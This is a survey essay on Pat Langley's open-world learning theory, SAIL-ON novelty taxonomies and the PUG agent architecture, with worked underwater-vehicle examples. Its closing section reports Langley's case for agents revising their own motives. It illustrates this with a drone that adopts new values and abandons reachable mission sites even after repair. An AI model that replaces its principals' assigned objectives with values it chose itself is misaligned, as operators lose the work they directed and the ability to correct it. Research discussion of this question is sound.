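# Pat Langley's work on open-world learning and novelty in autonomous agents

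## The problem Langley posed and the four abilities he says it needs

Pat Langley uses the term "open-world learning" for a problem faced by machines that work without supervision. A machine's surroundings change suddenly and without warning, and its performance drops. It then has to work out, from a little experience, which part of its knowledge is now wrong, and correct it. Langley calls an agent (a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) radically autonomous if it can revise its expertise in this way without help from its designers. Expertise here means all the knowledge the agent uses to perform, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. Researchers more broadly use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use. Open-world learning concerns shifts that are sudden and harmful,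 and that the agent deals with itself.

Langley has worked on machine learning since the 1970s. His publications in ML Anthology, an index of papers in the field, range from a 1977 description of BACON, a program that discovers empirical laws, to a 2025 paper on planning. He is critical of the field's dependence on massive training sets, and in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-like Learning* (Langley, 2022) he urged researchers to build systems that learn as people do instead of by statistical induction.

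Langley posed the open-world problem while at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. IDA released his five-page paper, *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), in November 2019, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in its 2020 conference proceedings. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) recalls that earlier AAAI presidential addresses had covered the subject. Eric Horvitz made it the theme of his in 2008, and Dietterich discussed unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours in his in 2016.

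The more immediate source was a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, DARPA planned 42 months of work under the programme manager Ted Senator. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) date the programme from 2019 to 2023 and list its three goals as finding scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, creating AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and demonstrating and evaluating those systems in several domains.

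Langley's 2020 paper draws on Senator's presentation to prospective bidders and acknowledges Senator's comments, but IDA and the Office of Naval Research funded it. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) acknowledges DARPA funding and credits SAIL-ON with introducing this class of problems. Langley and Senator wrote the 2025 journal introduction with two co-authors. None of these publications names a formal post for Langley in the programme.

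### The problem statement

Langley defines the task by its inputs and its output:

- Given: an agent architecture, meaning the fixed machinery of memory, perception and control, which uses expertise to operate in a range of settings.
- Given: expertise good enough for acceptable performance in those settings.
- Given: limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made performance worse.
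- Find: when the changes happened, and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again.

Langley assumes that changes are reasonably stable, so that they call for long-term learning rather than short-term adjustment. This excludes a gust that dies away after ten seconds. A drone's controller has to ride it out, but nothing the drone knows has become false. A battery that holds slightly less charge every month also falls outside the definition, because the decline is slow enough to leave time to gather data and retrain. If the organisers of a robot race announce a new rule, the agent already knows when the change took place and only has to adapt to it. A new current that sets in overnight and lasts for the season meets every condition, provided that it pushes an underwater vehicle off its route. Langley notes that some changes have no such effect. A change in the colour of the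 landscape, for example, may make no difference to an agent that collects objects, in which case it has nothing to repair.

Langley requires the agent to update its expertise faster than the environment changes, so whether a change counts as sudden or slow depends partly on the agent. The same warming of the water could be slow for a craft that surfaces every week and sudden for one that stays down for a year.

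### How the problem differs from its neighbours

Out-of-distribution detection addresses only the ability to notice novelty, and only in part. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) define it using the distances *d*₁ to *d*ₖ between a new input and each of the *k* classes the system has learned. The system treats the input as novel if min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) ≥ γ, where γ is a threshold set by the designer. For a classifier trained only on dogs and deer, a tiger would be far from both classes. This method flags the input but doesn't determine what to do next. It would also miss some open-world failures. If a vehicle veers to the right, its sonar images may all look ordinary, and the problem becomes apparent only when somebody compares the steering commands with the path.

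In continual learning, a system learns a series of tasks and tries to keep its old skills while using them to learn new ones. Liu and colleagues point out that users or engineers normally supply each task and its training data, so the system doesn't have to discover that a new task has begun. Transfer learning applies existing expertise to a new situation, but Langley observes that someone has already told the agent about the change.

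In industry, the most common answer is for developers to retrain the system. Holder and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a fleet collects data, engineers retrain the software, and every car receives the new version. Waymo's robotaxis provide an example from 2026. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department also cited a car that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

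It was the second pause of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective actions, and freeway rides returned gradually from late July. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars over a software fault. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that the fault could take the cars into closed construction zones at speed. The regulator said cars kept entering such zones after the corrections. People revised the expertise over a period of months, and their first revision did not fix the problem. But designers could foresee a closed lane, so the case is better evidence about who repairs such systems than about how they handle the truly unexpected.

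### Four elements and a vehicle that veers right

Langley, citing Senator, lists four abilities that a radically autonomous agent appears to need. A performance element perceives, infers, plans and steers using the agent's existing expertise. A monitoring element compares observations with expectations and detects anomalies in the surroundings or the agent's own behaviour. A diagnostic element traces the anomaly to some part of the expertise, generates hypotheses about the cause and selects among them. A repair element then revises that part.

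Langley's running example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, built for work near the surface in one coastal area, that enters unfamiliar water. In one anomaly he mentions, the vehicle veers to the right. Possible causes include a cross current, which calls for a controller that takes account of currents, and a misaligned propeller, which calls for a new model of the propeller. He gives no figures, so the numbers that follow are invented.

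Suppose the vehicle travels through the water at 2 metres per second, first north and then south, for 300 seconds each way, holding its heading by compass. Its expertise predicts no sideways drift, and seabed beacons give its position to within about 5 metres. On this trip it drifts to the right at 0.1 metres per second. If the monitoring element raises an alarm at 15 metres of drift, three times the normal error, it does so after 150 seconds. By the end of the northward leg, the vehicle is 30 metres east of its line.

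A current and a bad propeller would explain this equally well, and travelling farther north would not show which is responsible. Turning the craft around would, because a current would still push it in the same direction relative to the seabed, while the effect of a bad propeller would turn with the craft.

| Hypothesis (invented figures) | Drift on the way out, heading north | Drift on the way back, heading south | Position at the end |
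|---|---|---|---|
| Current flowing east at 0.1 m/s | 30 m to the craft's right | 30 m to the craft's left | 60 m east of the start |
| Propeller pushing the craft to its right at 0.1 m/s | 30 m to the craft's right | 30 m to the craft's right | Back at the start |

If the vehicle drifts left on the way back, the diagnostic element can keep the current as an explanation and rule out the propeller. (No drift would suggest that both were contributing, each at half strength.) To correct for a current, the vehicle must point about 2.9 degrees into it, left when going north and right when going south. To correct for the propeller, it must point 2.9 degrees left on every leg.

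A wrong diagnosis would do more harm than no diagnosis. If the agent corrects for a bad propeller when the real cause is a current, the vehicle holds its line going north. Going south, however, the correction pushes it east at 0.1 metres per second on top of the current, and it drifts 60 metres on that leg, compared with 30 with no correction.

Langley adds that the four elements need an architecture that specifies how they interact. In the example, the mission may require heading north for another hour while the diagnosis requires a turn, so the architecture has to determine which takes priority.

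### The argument, and what can be said against it

Langley starts from the claim that every system in the field will inevitably meet conditions its expertise does not fit. His examples for the vehicle include unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers and a volcanic vent whose chemistry degrades the batteries. A designer could respond by preparing the vehicle more broadly. If engineers train the controller in simulation on thousands of combinations of current, visibility and propeller fault, it will have practised in currents that would defeat a narrowly trained vehicle. It might even infer the current from its last minute of motion and correct for it, without a separate diagnosis. Dietterich lists a related method, robust optimization, which allows in advance for errors in the system's model. Langley could reply that designers can vary only what they think of varying, and nobody simulates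 the chemistry of a vent they have not imagined. That seems right, but better preparation still makes the remaining surprises rarer, and Langley does not estimate how often they occur or how serious they are.

He next argues that neither of the field's two ways of producing expertise, writing it by hand or learning it from large training sets, can deal with such a misfit. DARPA had similarly concluded that expert systems, which run on hand-written rules, failed partly because they were brittle and partly because constant updating was expensive. Yet industry does update its systems, and the results can be good. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and by its own count its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Central updating also lets a regulator examine a definite version of the software. Bryan Reimer,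 an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which already makes its safety figures hard to interpret. Those figures would be even harder to interpret if each car rewrote its own expertise. Langley's premise is therefore most persuasive for machines that no engineer can reach in time, such as underwater craft and planetary rovers, and weaker for robotaxis, although he also names self-driving vehicles.

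Langley objects that reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, needs millions of repeated runs. A physical agent cannot make that many without a simulator, and no simulator will be available for an environment that nobody foresaw. But that figure applies to learning a skill more or less from nothing. A vehicle that already steers well and needs a correction of 2.9 degrees has much less to learn, and once it has revised its model of the water it could practise inside that model. One SAIL-ON team combined reinforcement learning with symbolic planning in an agent that adapts when events violate the planner's expectations. Langley is arguing against reinforcement learning as the whole solution, and that argument holds, but it leaves room for reinforcement learning as a component.

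Langley defends his most important premise the least. He writes that only some aspects of an environment will change and that expertise is modular, so relearning everything would be slow and wasteful. This is plausible for a set of rules or equations, since an engineer can replace the propeller equation and leave the sonar equations alone, but it is doubtful for neural networks. Liu and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task alters weights it learned for earlier tasks and makes it worse at them. Forgetting does not prove that a network has no separable parts, since ordinary training might alter parts that could have been left alone, but it does show that local repair can't be assumed to work. Langley's problem statement allows expertise to be either handcrafted or learned, but his argument for repair over relearning fits handcrafted expertise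 much better.

The claim that changes are piecemeal is easier to defend, even for a change with global effects. Thicker water would affect nearly all of the vehicle's movements, but the repair might require changing only one number. Langley conjectures that agents will recover faster from global changes than from local ones, because global changes generate more data.

Last, he reviews eight existing approaches and argues that each supplies part of what is needed. Model-based diagnosis finds faults in a specific case but does not revise general models. Change detection in data streams typically serves classification, and theory revision uses training cases to improve an existing predictive model. He concludes that some combination of these approaches, organised into an agent architecture, holds promise.

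Liu and colleagues wrote that Langley's position paper presented "blue-sky ideas" without sufficient detail or an implemented system. This is accurate, since Langley reports no program or experiment, declines to propose a formal notation for environments, and does not explain how the diagnostic element would generate its hypotheses. He could still be right about the gap, but only a working system can show that combining the abilities would achieve what he promises. The framework that Liu and colleagues offer instead does not show this either, at least for Langley's kind of agent. Their example is a hotel robot that meets an unknown guest, asks for a name, takes pictures and learns the face, but an underwater vehicle has nobody to ask. SAIL-ON later produced agents closer to Langley's outline. Holder and colleagues describe one called HYDRA, which monitors its own behaviour, detects when it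 diverges from expectations, and looks for changes to its model that bring the two back into line.

One doubt about the four elements is that an agent may keep up its performance after a change without detecting it or learning anything, because its method never depended on what changed. Holder and colleagues call this resilience and report that it occurred in some of the SAIL-ON tests. The vehicle could also be resilient if it checked its position against the beacons every few seconds and steered back towards its line. It would then stay close to its course whether the cause was a current or a faulty propeller, without needing to know which. Diagnosis becomes worthwhile when such feedback is missing, or when a later decision depends on the cause, such as whether to bring the vehicle home and fix the propeller.

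## What counts as a novelty

Researchers disagree about whether a vehicle has met a novelty if it stays on course in an unfamiliar current without having to learn anything. Some, including Langley, define a novelty as a change in the environment, regardless of which agent is there. Others define it as a mismatch between the environment and what a particular agent has experienced so far. The definition determines which changes an experimenter should use in tests and whether two agents can ever face the same novelty.

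### Langley's description of an environment

Langley describes an environment in terms of four elements. The first is a setting in space and time, which has dimensions, a size, and fields, which are attributes such as salinity or illumination that vary with place and time. The second is the structures in this setting. Physical structures are objects and their categories, while mental structures are the perceptions, beliefs and knowledge in agents' memories. The third is the processes that change structures over time. Physical processes such as falling or heat exchange run without any agent, control processes run only when an agent acts, and perceptual processes turn facts about objects into an agent's perceptions. The fourth is the constraints on what can happen. A physical constraint might be that an agent can lift an object only if the agent's strength exceeds the object's weight. Mental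 constraints are the goals, values and social norms of the other agents, who can ignore them, as a driver can ignore a speed limit.

Langley's approach to novelty builds on Herbert Simon and Glenn Lea's 1974 idea that learning is a search through a space of possible models. Such a search needs operators that turn one model into another. Langley proposes to state these operators as transformations on the elements of an environment, such as adding a process, removing a category of object, or altering a parameter. A theory of novelty would then be a formal language for such transformations, and a series of them would lead from one possible world to another. An experimenter could apply a transformation to a simulator, and an agent could try the same one on its own model to catch up with the change.

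The table gives a change for each element, based on Langley's examples, and adds what his underwater vehicle might observe. It also lists the nine types of novelty in Senator's 2019 presentation of SAIL-ON. Langley matched these types to his own elements in a footnote.

| Element | SAIL-ON types in 2019 | Example of a transformation | What the vehicle might observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time setting | Environment | A current reverses | Its usual correction for the current now doubles the drift |
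| Physical structures | Object classes, object attributes | A new species arrives | Sonar echoes match no category it knows |
| Mental structures | Representations | Another craft changes its belief about who is an ally | A craft that used to keep its distance blocks the way |
| Physical processes | Interactions | A chemical reaction runs at a new rate | The batteries drain faster than expected |
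| Control processes | Capabilities | The vehicle's turning speed changes | The same turn takes 20 seconds instead of 12 |
| Perceptual processes | None | A blind spot appears | Objects vanish from one part of the sonar image |
| Physical constraints | Relations | A reaction no longer needs warm water | Metal corrodes in cold water, where it used to last |
| Mental constraints | Goals, context | The rules of a race change | Rivals pass on the side they used to leave free |

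Langley allows the agent's model to use an entirely different notation from the description of the environment. "Add a process" is a clear instruction for a model made of equations, but it has no obvious counterpart in the weights of a neural network. For a neural network agent, transformations like this one describe the test but don't explain how the agent learns about the change.

### From nine types to eight

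When DARPA (2019) announced SAIL-ON, it asked for software that would generate novel situations at distinct levels of a hierarchy. A working group in the programme revised the hierarchy several times, and Holder and colleagues give the final version. Its levels for objects, agents and actions concern single entities, while those for relations and interactions concern several. The remaining levels, environment, goals and events, make up a group called complex phenomena.

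Their chess examples make the types easier to tell apart. Adding columns to the board is an object novelty. Swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops is a relation novelty, since it concerns a static arrangement of several pieces. A rule that capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own is an interaction novelty. A rule that moves all the pieces forward one square every three turns, whatever the players do, is an environment novelty.

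The borders are less clear outside chess. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) apply a version with "rules" in place of "environment" to a simulated air strike. They class a broken sensor that transmits no data as a relation novelty and one that transmits false data as an interaction novelty. They acknowledge that some novelties fit more than one level, and that a higher level is not necessarily harder to handle. The revision also removed the natural place for a novelty such as a bent propeller. The nine early types included capabilities, which Langley matched to control processes, but in the final version actions cover only the behaviour of other agents.

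SAIL-ON also mixed the two views of novelty. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test bed for physical reasoning, the programme defined a novelty as a situation that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. That definition depends on the agent, but the eight types sort changes by the part of the environment they affect.

### Novelty relative to an agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, published in 2021, worked out the agent-centred view mathematically. They separate the state of the world, the agent's observation of it, and the agent's internal state. The experience tensor, *E*, contains every world state the agent has met so far. It is external to the agent, so a state that the agent met and forgot still belongs to it. A dissimilarity function, *D*, measures how much two states differ for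 the purposes of a task, and a threshold, δ, sets how much difference to tolerate. They then define three types of novelty for a new state *w*′:

- World novelty: min *D*₁(*w*, *w*′) > δ₁, with the minimum taken over all *w* in *E*. The new state is far from everything the agent has met.
- Observation novelty: min *D*₂(*w*, *w*′) > δ₂, where *D*₂ compares the states as they appear through the agent's sensors.
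- Agent novelty: the agent assigns its observation to an internal state that means "novel", or cannot assign it to any state. An agent that mistakes a new thing for a familiar one has no agent novelty.

Suppose the underwater vehicle has met only still water, and let *D*₂ be the distance in metres between its expected and measured positions after a 300-second leg. If the threshold δ₂ is 15 metres, a sideways current of 0.1 metres per second is an observation novelty because it shifts the vehicle 30 metres. A current of 0.02 metres per second shifts it only 6 metres, so it is not an observation novelty, but it could still be a world novelty if *D*₁ compares the currents themselves. The stronger current becomes an agent novelty only if the vehicle flags it.

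Boult and colleagues then use regret to sort novelties by their consequences. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available on the same observation. They call a novelty "managed" if regret stays minimal.

The researchers tried these definitions on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent sees the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not gravity or the force of its own push. They gave a near-optimal agent a fixed internal model and then changed the world. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force made the agent's predictions wrong but did not hurt its performance. SAIL-ON's evaluators saw the same resilience. An agent's expertise can therefore be wrong without hurting its performance. A steady sideways force did hurt performance,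 and more so as the force grew.

Once the sideways force exceeds the agent's push of 10 units, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Performance collapses, but regret is close to zero because the best available action fails too. Regret therefore measures only the harm that better expertise could prevent. Langley's problem statement has no separate term for this preventable harm, but he does ask for revised expertise that restores acceptable performance, which is impossible here.

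Boult and colleagues also argue that a generative theory such as Langley's must be incomplete, because a world is closed by definition if a researcher can list its possible versions and the transformations between them. They are right that no fixed vocabulary covers every surprise. But a short list of transformations can generate endless combinations, and a test needs only a change that the agent and its designers did not expect. The objection also partly applies to their own theory, since somebody has to specify the space of world states and the dissimilarity function before the definitions apply.

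### Four hard cases

Langley still classes the recoloured landscape as a transformation, even though it leaves an object-collecting agent with nothing to repair. His account of change is thus much broader than his account of the problem, and the two are easy to confuse. *OpenMIND*, a presentation of one SAIL-ON agent by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, credits him with defining novelty as detectable, sudden and persistent change. That version omits the harm and adds a requirement that the agent can detect the change.

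For Boult and colleagues, the answer depends on the measure *D*. If *D* ignores colour, nothing novel has happened, and if it includes colour, the change is a managed novelty. They warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, because a novel state can affect it unpredictably. Colour would matter, for instance, if the agent found objects by their contrast with the ground. The term "nuisance" novelty also has more than one meaning. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a set of test environments, uses it for a novelty that affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. Boult and colleagues use it for a novelty whose regret differs greatly when calculated from the world rather than from the observations.

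Langley's problem statement has a larger weakness, which appears when a change could help the agent. Musliner and colleagues describe a Minecraft-like game, Polycraft, in which breaking trees into logs uses fewer points with an axe, but making an axe uses more points than it can save in one game. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a tree uses 10 points by hand and 4 with an axe, that a game requires five trees, and that making an axe uses 50 points. An agent that finds an axe and ignores it uses 50 points on trees, as usual, so its performance has not dropped and it has nothing to learn under Langley's definition. Yet it could have used only 20, so its regret, the difference between the two, is 30 points. If it finds only the recipe, ignoring it is the right choice and regret is zero. Performance drops in neither case, but regret distinguishes them. Chadwick and colleagues likewise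 set helpful novelties aside, which is reasonable for a study of robustness but leaves out part of what an adaptive agent could do.

Suppose two vehicles enter the same current and only one has encountered such a current before. The transformation is the same for both. Under Langley's problem statement, however, only a vehicle whose performance drops has something to learn, so his definition of the task refers to the agent even though his theory of change does not. Boult and colleagues define novelty itself relative to the agent's experience, so the current is novel only to the vehicle whose experience tensor lacks it. If the experienced vehicle has forgotten the current and flags it as new, they call this faux novelty. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because an experimenter has to know what each agent has encountered, and nobody can list that for a model trained on a large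 part of the public internet.

An agent can observe the effects of a change that it cannot sense directly. The CartPole agent has no sensor for gravity, for example, but it can observe how a change in gravity alters the pole's motion. Boult and colleagues reserve "imperceptible" for a world novelty that is not an observation novelty. Their example is a second cart and pole, out of view, that never influences the first. An agent cannot respond to this directly and does not need to. A hidden cause that does harm, such as an invisible pendulum that occasionally hits the pole, is more of a problem. In Langley's terms this is an added structure or process, and the agent's only clue may be its falling score. Musliner and colleagues gave their agent a last resort for such situations in a game based on Angry Birds. If it sees nothing new and no targets but the game has not ended, it shoots at anything.

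### A formal language for transformations

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, write that Langley describes environmental change "without a rigorous framework". They also object that definitions based on the agent's point of view prevent direct comparison between agents with different views of the world. They define a novelty as the difference between two environments, independent of any agent and of any moment in time.

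They express this difference in T-SAL, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language, which they based on a family of languages for writing planning problems. An environment in T-SAL has two parts. The domain defines the dynamics: the types of things, actions, events, and continuous processes. The scenario generator draws the objects and values at the start of each run and sets how to score performance. R-transformations change the domain, and T-transformations change the scenario generator.

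One of their R-transformations gives CartPole agents a limited budget for pushing. It adds an effect to the push action that reduces the budget by the force used, and a precondition that the budget must exceed that force. A T-transformation sets the starting budget at 100. If every push has a force of 1, the agent can push 99 times without noticing a change, unless it can see the budget. The hundredth push fails because the remaining budget of 1 does not exceed the force required, and the agent can no longer steer.

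As an example of a pure T-transformation, they add moving blocks to CartPole and double the blocks' starting velocities, from 1 or −1 to 2 or −2, without changing the laws of motion. If a block starts 10 units from a stationary cart and moves straight towards it at constant speed, it arrives after 5 time units instead of 10. An agent that calculates each block's path from its current velocity may cope without learning anything, but one that has memorised when to expect a block will fail.

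Molineaux and colleagues write a logical test for each of SAIL-ON's eight types. For an object novelty, the new type or property must affect the dynamics or the score, so a new colour that affects neither does not count. These tests make Langley's proposal precise enough for a computer to generate transformations at random and for another laboratory to repeat them exactly.

They admit two limitations. T-SAL cannot state what an agent can observe, so it cannot express a robot's loss of its GPS signal. Langley's informal scheme covers more here because it includes perceptual processes. The category of a change can also depend on how a person chose to describe the environment. If that person treats the bent propeller's sideways thrust as a property of the vehicle, a change in it can count as an agent novelty. If they write the thrust into the effects of the vehicle's own steering action, the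 change appears to fit none of the eight tests, because the test for actions excludes anything the agent under test can do itself.

### Whether the two views can be joined

The environment-centred definition suits test builders. It gives them changes to make that others can reproduce, and it lets them compare agents with different histories and internal formats. Molineaux and colleagues concede that the agent-centred definition is better for finding out how prepared a particular agent is. It also helps evaluators interpret results by separating changes the agent handled from those it could not have perceived or that no action could have remedied.

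Some researchers already combine Boult's and Langley's approaches. *NovGrid* (2022), which presents a set of grid-world tests, adopts Boult and colleagues' idea of world novelty but produces its novelties by editing objects and actions, much as Langley proposed. In one example, a door that used to need one key now needs two. Boult and colleagues accept that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions.

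No single theory of novelty has followed. In the slides *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, from about 2024, Scheirer, who co-authored the agent-centred theory, lists as an open question whether environmental and agent-centred novelty can be reconciled, and asks whether a hierarchy of novelties has any theoretical basis. The slides also mention a possible way to connect the two kinds of novelty, representation edit distance, which measures how much an agent's skill program has to change, in bits, between the old environment and the new. This would quantify a transformation for a given agent, but it relies on good approximations to programs that are optimal in theory. Until such a measure works in practice, an experimenter can specify exactly what has changed in an environment and still not know how much a particular agent will have to learn.

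## Why fast learning needs prior knowledge, and whether agents should revise their motives

An agent that must use a few observations to work out what has changed cannot consider every possible explanation. In his 2022 paper, *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley argues that such an agent needs a strong inductive bias, meaning a restriction on which models it considers, or in what order. For example, a program that fits only straight lines needs just two points to determine its line, whereas a program that can fit any curve has infinitely many that pass through those points. In a footnote, Langley rejects some researchers' reading of "open-world learning" to mean that nothing may restrict the learner in advance, as both a faulty inference and an unrealistic demand.

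An agent's existing expertise supplies some of the bias it needs to learn quickly. If only one thing has changed, most of what the agent knows still holds, so it can look for a new model close to the old one. This relies on Langley's premise that expertise is modular. Even then, a great many models are close to the old one, so Langley looks for further constraints in the agent's design.

### Architectures that fix the kinds of knowledge

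A cognitive architecture is a theory of the parts of an intelligent system that stay the same from task to task, namely its memories, the way their contents are represented, and the processes that use and change those contents. Langley compares it to the architecture of a building, which fixes the floors and rooms but not the furniture. Soar and ACT-R, two well-known examples, both use condition-action rules but control them differently. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), ACT-R relies on measures of activation and utility, while Soar responds to an impasse by setting up a subproblem and can store the result as new knowledge.

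These architectures require an agent to add knowledge piece by piece while it goes on acting, but they place few limits on what the knowledge is about. Langley notes that the Common Model of Cognition, a 2017 proposal by other researchers, does not even distinguish beliefs from goals. Such generality is useful across many settings, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists Soar agents in robots, computer games and large simulations. But this generality leaves too many possibilities open for a damaged vehicle that has little time to learn.

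Langley proposes "content-laden" architectures for agents that act in the physical world. Their long-term knowledge would consist of concepts (categories of objects and relations), maps (places and their layout), skills (what the agent's own actions do) and processes (natural mechanisms that change things). The agent would compare what it perceives with what its model predicts. When the two differed, it would consider only hypotheses that add or change a concept, map, skill or process.

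The drifting underwater vehicle illustrates how this cuts the number of candidate repairs, again with invented figures. Suppose the vehicle records 12 quantities, such as depth, heading and salinity, and a general architecture lets it explain the drift with a rule that has any two of them as conditions. That gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 candidates. Now suppose the architecture requires the explanation to be a process, which must specify what pushes the craft and in which direction. If only the propeller, the rudder and the water can push, and the direction can stay fixed relative to either the seabed or the craft, there are 3 × 2 = 6 candidates. If each 300-second leg of travel at best halves the candidates, the vehicle needs at least seven legs (35 minutes) to find the right one among 66, but at least three (15 minutes) among six.

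Much of the reduction comes from the list of three things that can push, which is knowledge specific to underwater craft. Langley wants constraints that hold for physical settings in general, and those alone would give a smaller reduction.

Some evidence that prior knowledge reduces the need for data comes from robotics. Sridharan's *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* describes agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination. They reason with prior knowledge of the domain and learn small decision trees to predict what their partners will do. He reports that they outperformed leading methods after 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand. The simplicity of the trees also restricts what the agents can learn, so the result supports strong bias in general but not Langley's four kinds of knowledge in particular.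 Even 5,000 examples are far more than a vehicle could collect in a few legs.

### PUG as a concrete case

Langley has helped to build an architecture along these lines, called PUG. *A Unified Formalism for Constructing Embodied Agents* (Langley, Katz and Sridharan, 2023) describes its separate notations for concepts, skills, processes and motives. A motive is a general knowledge structure that specifies how much a kind of situation or activity is worth to an agent. The paper leaves most knowledge of places and maps to later work.

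In their running example, a simulated robot must reach an object. The concept of being at the object matches the robot's situation to a degree between 0 and 1, which rises as the robot gets closer. When the match is 0.518, the mismatch is 0.482, and the skill for approaching sets the speed to 0.3 × 0.482 = 0.145 units per cycle. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches. A process then predicts that, with the object 5.105 units away and 33 degrees off the robot's heading, one cycle will bring the robot 0.121 units closer.

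Before the robot moves, PUG uses its processes to simulate a plan and its motives to score it. The motives assign 10 points for reaching the target and −20 for every cycle in which the robot overlaps an obstacle. Langley and Katz (2022) report a run with three obstacles in *Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture*. The direct route scored −1.137 on average because it went through one of the obstacles. Swerving around that obstacle raised the score only to −0.652 because the robot then hit another, and a second swerve raised it to 0.097.

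This design looks well suited to repair. If the robot came only 0.06 units closer instead of the predicted 0.121, the agent could suspect the movement process and might need to change only one number in it. But neither paper shows PUG doing this. People wrote its knowledge by hand and demonstrated the system in simulation. *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, a talk abstract by Langley, describes an earlier version that detects anomalies and then replans, which changes the plan but need not change the knowledge behind it. Langley and colleagues claim neither new abilities nor greater robustness for PUG, and they leave learning to future work. Others have attempted that step. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) studies how agents with explicit models can reason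 about novelties. PUG shows that a program can run on typed knowledge, but not that such knowledge speeds up recovery.

### When the bias excludes the change

A bias narrow enough to help can also rule out the change that occurs. Suppose nothing is pushing the underwater vehicle, but its compass has started to read 2.9 degrees too low. The vehicle then drifts to its right at 0.1 metres per second on both the northward and the southward leg, just as it would with a bad propeller. None of the six candidates is a faulty sensor, so the agent blames the propeller, points 2.9 degrees to the left and stays on course. The repair seems to work, but the vehicle now maps an object 200 metres straight ahead 10 metres too far to the left.

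Langley's 2022 list of knowledge has a similar gap, with no obvious place for a model of the agent's own sensors, although his 2020 description of environments included perceptual processes. In PUG's published examples, every direct perception gets the full score of 1.0. Dietterich describes the general problem, which is that a narrow AI system can represent and reason about only the problem space of its task.

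One remedy is to use the bias to order the search instead of limiting it, which Langley's account of bias allows. The agent would try the six candidates first and consider others only if all six failed, by which point it would have wasted three legs. With the faulty compass, though, the propeller hypothesis fits the vehicle's track perfectly. The agent therefore has no reason to look further until it sights the same object from the opposite side and finds that the two positions differ by 20 metres.

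Langley is right that the learner needs constraints. But even with constraints, the designer must anticipate what kinds of things can change, though this is easier than anticipating every change.

### Changing what the agent wants

Langley holds that a complete theory of open-world learning must let agents revise their motives, which give them reasons to act, as well as the concepts, maps, skills and processes that describe the world. He imagines an Olympic runner who hurts a knee so badly that he can no longer expect to win races. The runner could keep competing in the same circles, or he could learn to value golf or mentoring young athletes. A drone with damaged rotors may likewise be unable to meet some of its mission's objectives, and Langley asks whether it should change what it values. He considers changing motives even more central to autonomy than revising a model of the world.

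Langley calls the revision of motives unexplored territory and only outlines possible mechanisms. An agent that keeps falling short might lower its expectations, and raise them if it later does better. It might change the value attached to a motive or the conditions under which the motive applies. New concepts and skills could lead to new motives, perhaps modelled on motives for similar things. An agent could also infer others' motives from their behaviour and imitate them.

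Revising a model, lowering an expectation and changing a value are different things. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it photographs, and rotor damage leaves only six within range. If it revises its model of the world, it learns its new range and plans a route to those six, but it would still prefer to photograph all ten. If it lowers its expectation, it accepts 60 points as a good result and stops treating each flight as a failure to diagnose. If it changes its values, it may come to prefer relaying radio signals and skip sites it could reach. After an engineer repairs the rotors, a drone that only revised its model will return to photographing ten sites once it discovers its restored range. One with a lowered expectation may settle for six for a while, and one with new values may never resume photographing all ten.

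Much behavior that looks like a change of motive can occur without one. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, tested a planner with a single fixed set of penalties. Its navy ship had to protect four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a 7 × 7 grid. The penalty was 1 point for a move, 40 for a destroyed navy ship and 80 for a destroyed cargo ship. Before each move, the planner sampled 30 possible situations, looked five steps ahead in each, and chose the action with the lowest average penalty. Over 200 random worlds, it beat every alternative except a planner that could see the submarines. The ship patrolled although nobody had given it that goal. In one example, it stayed still because it believed there were no submarines. An attack on two cargo ships changed that belief, and the ship reconsidered its actions under the same penalties.

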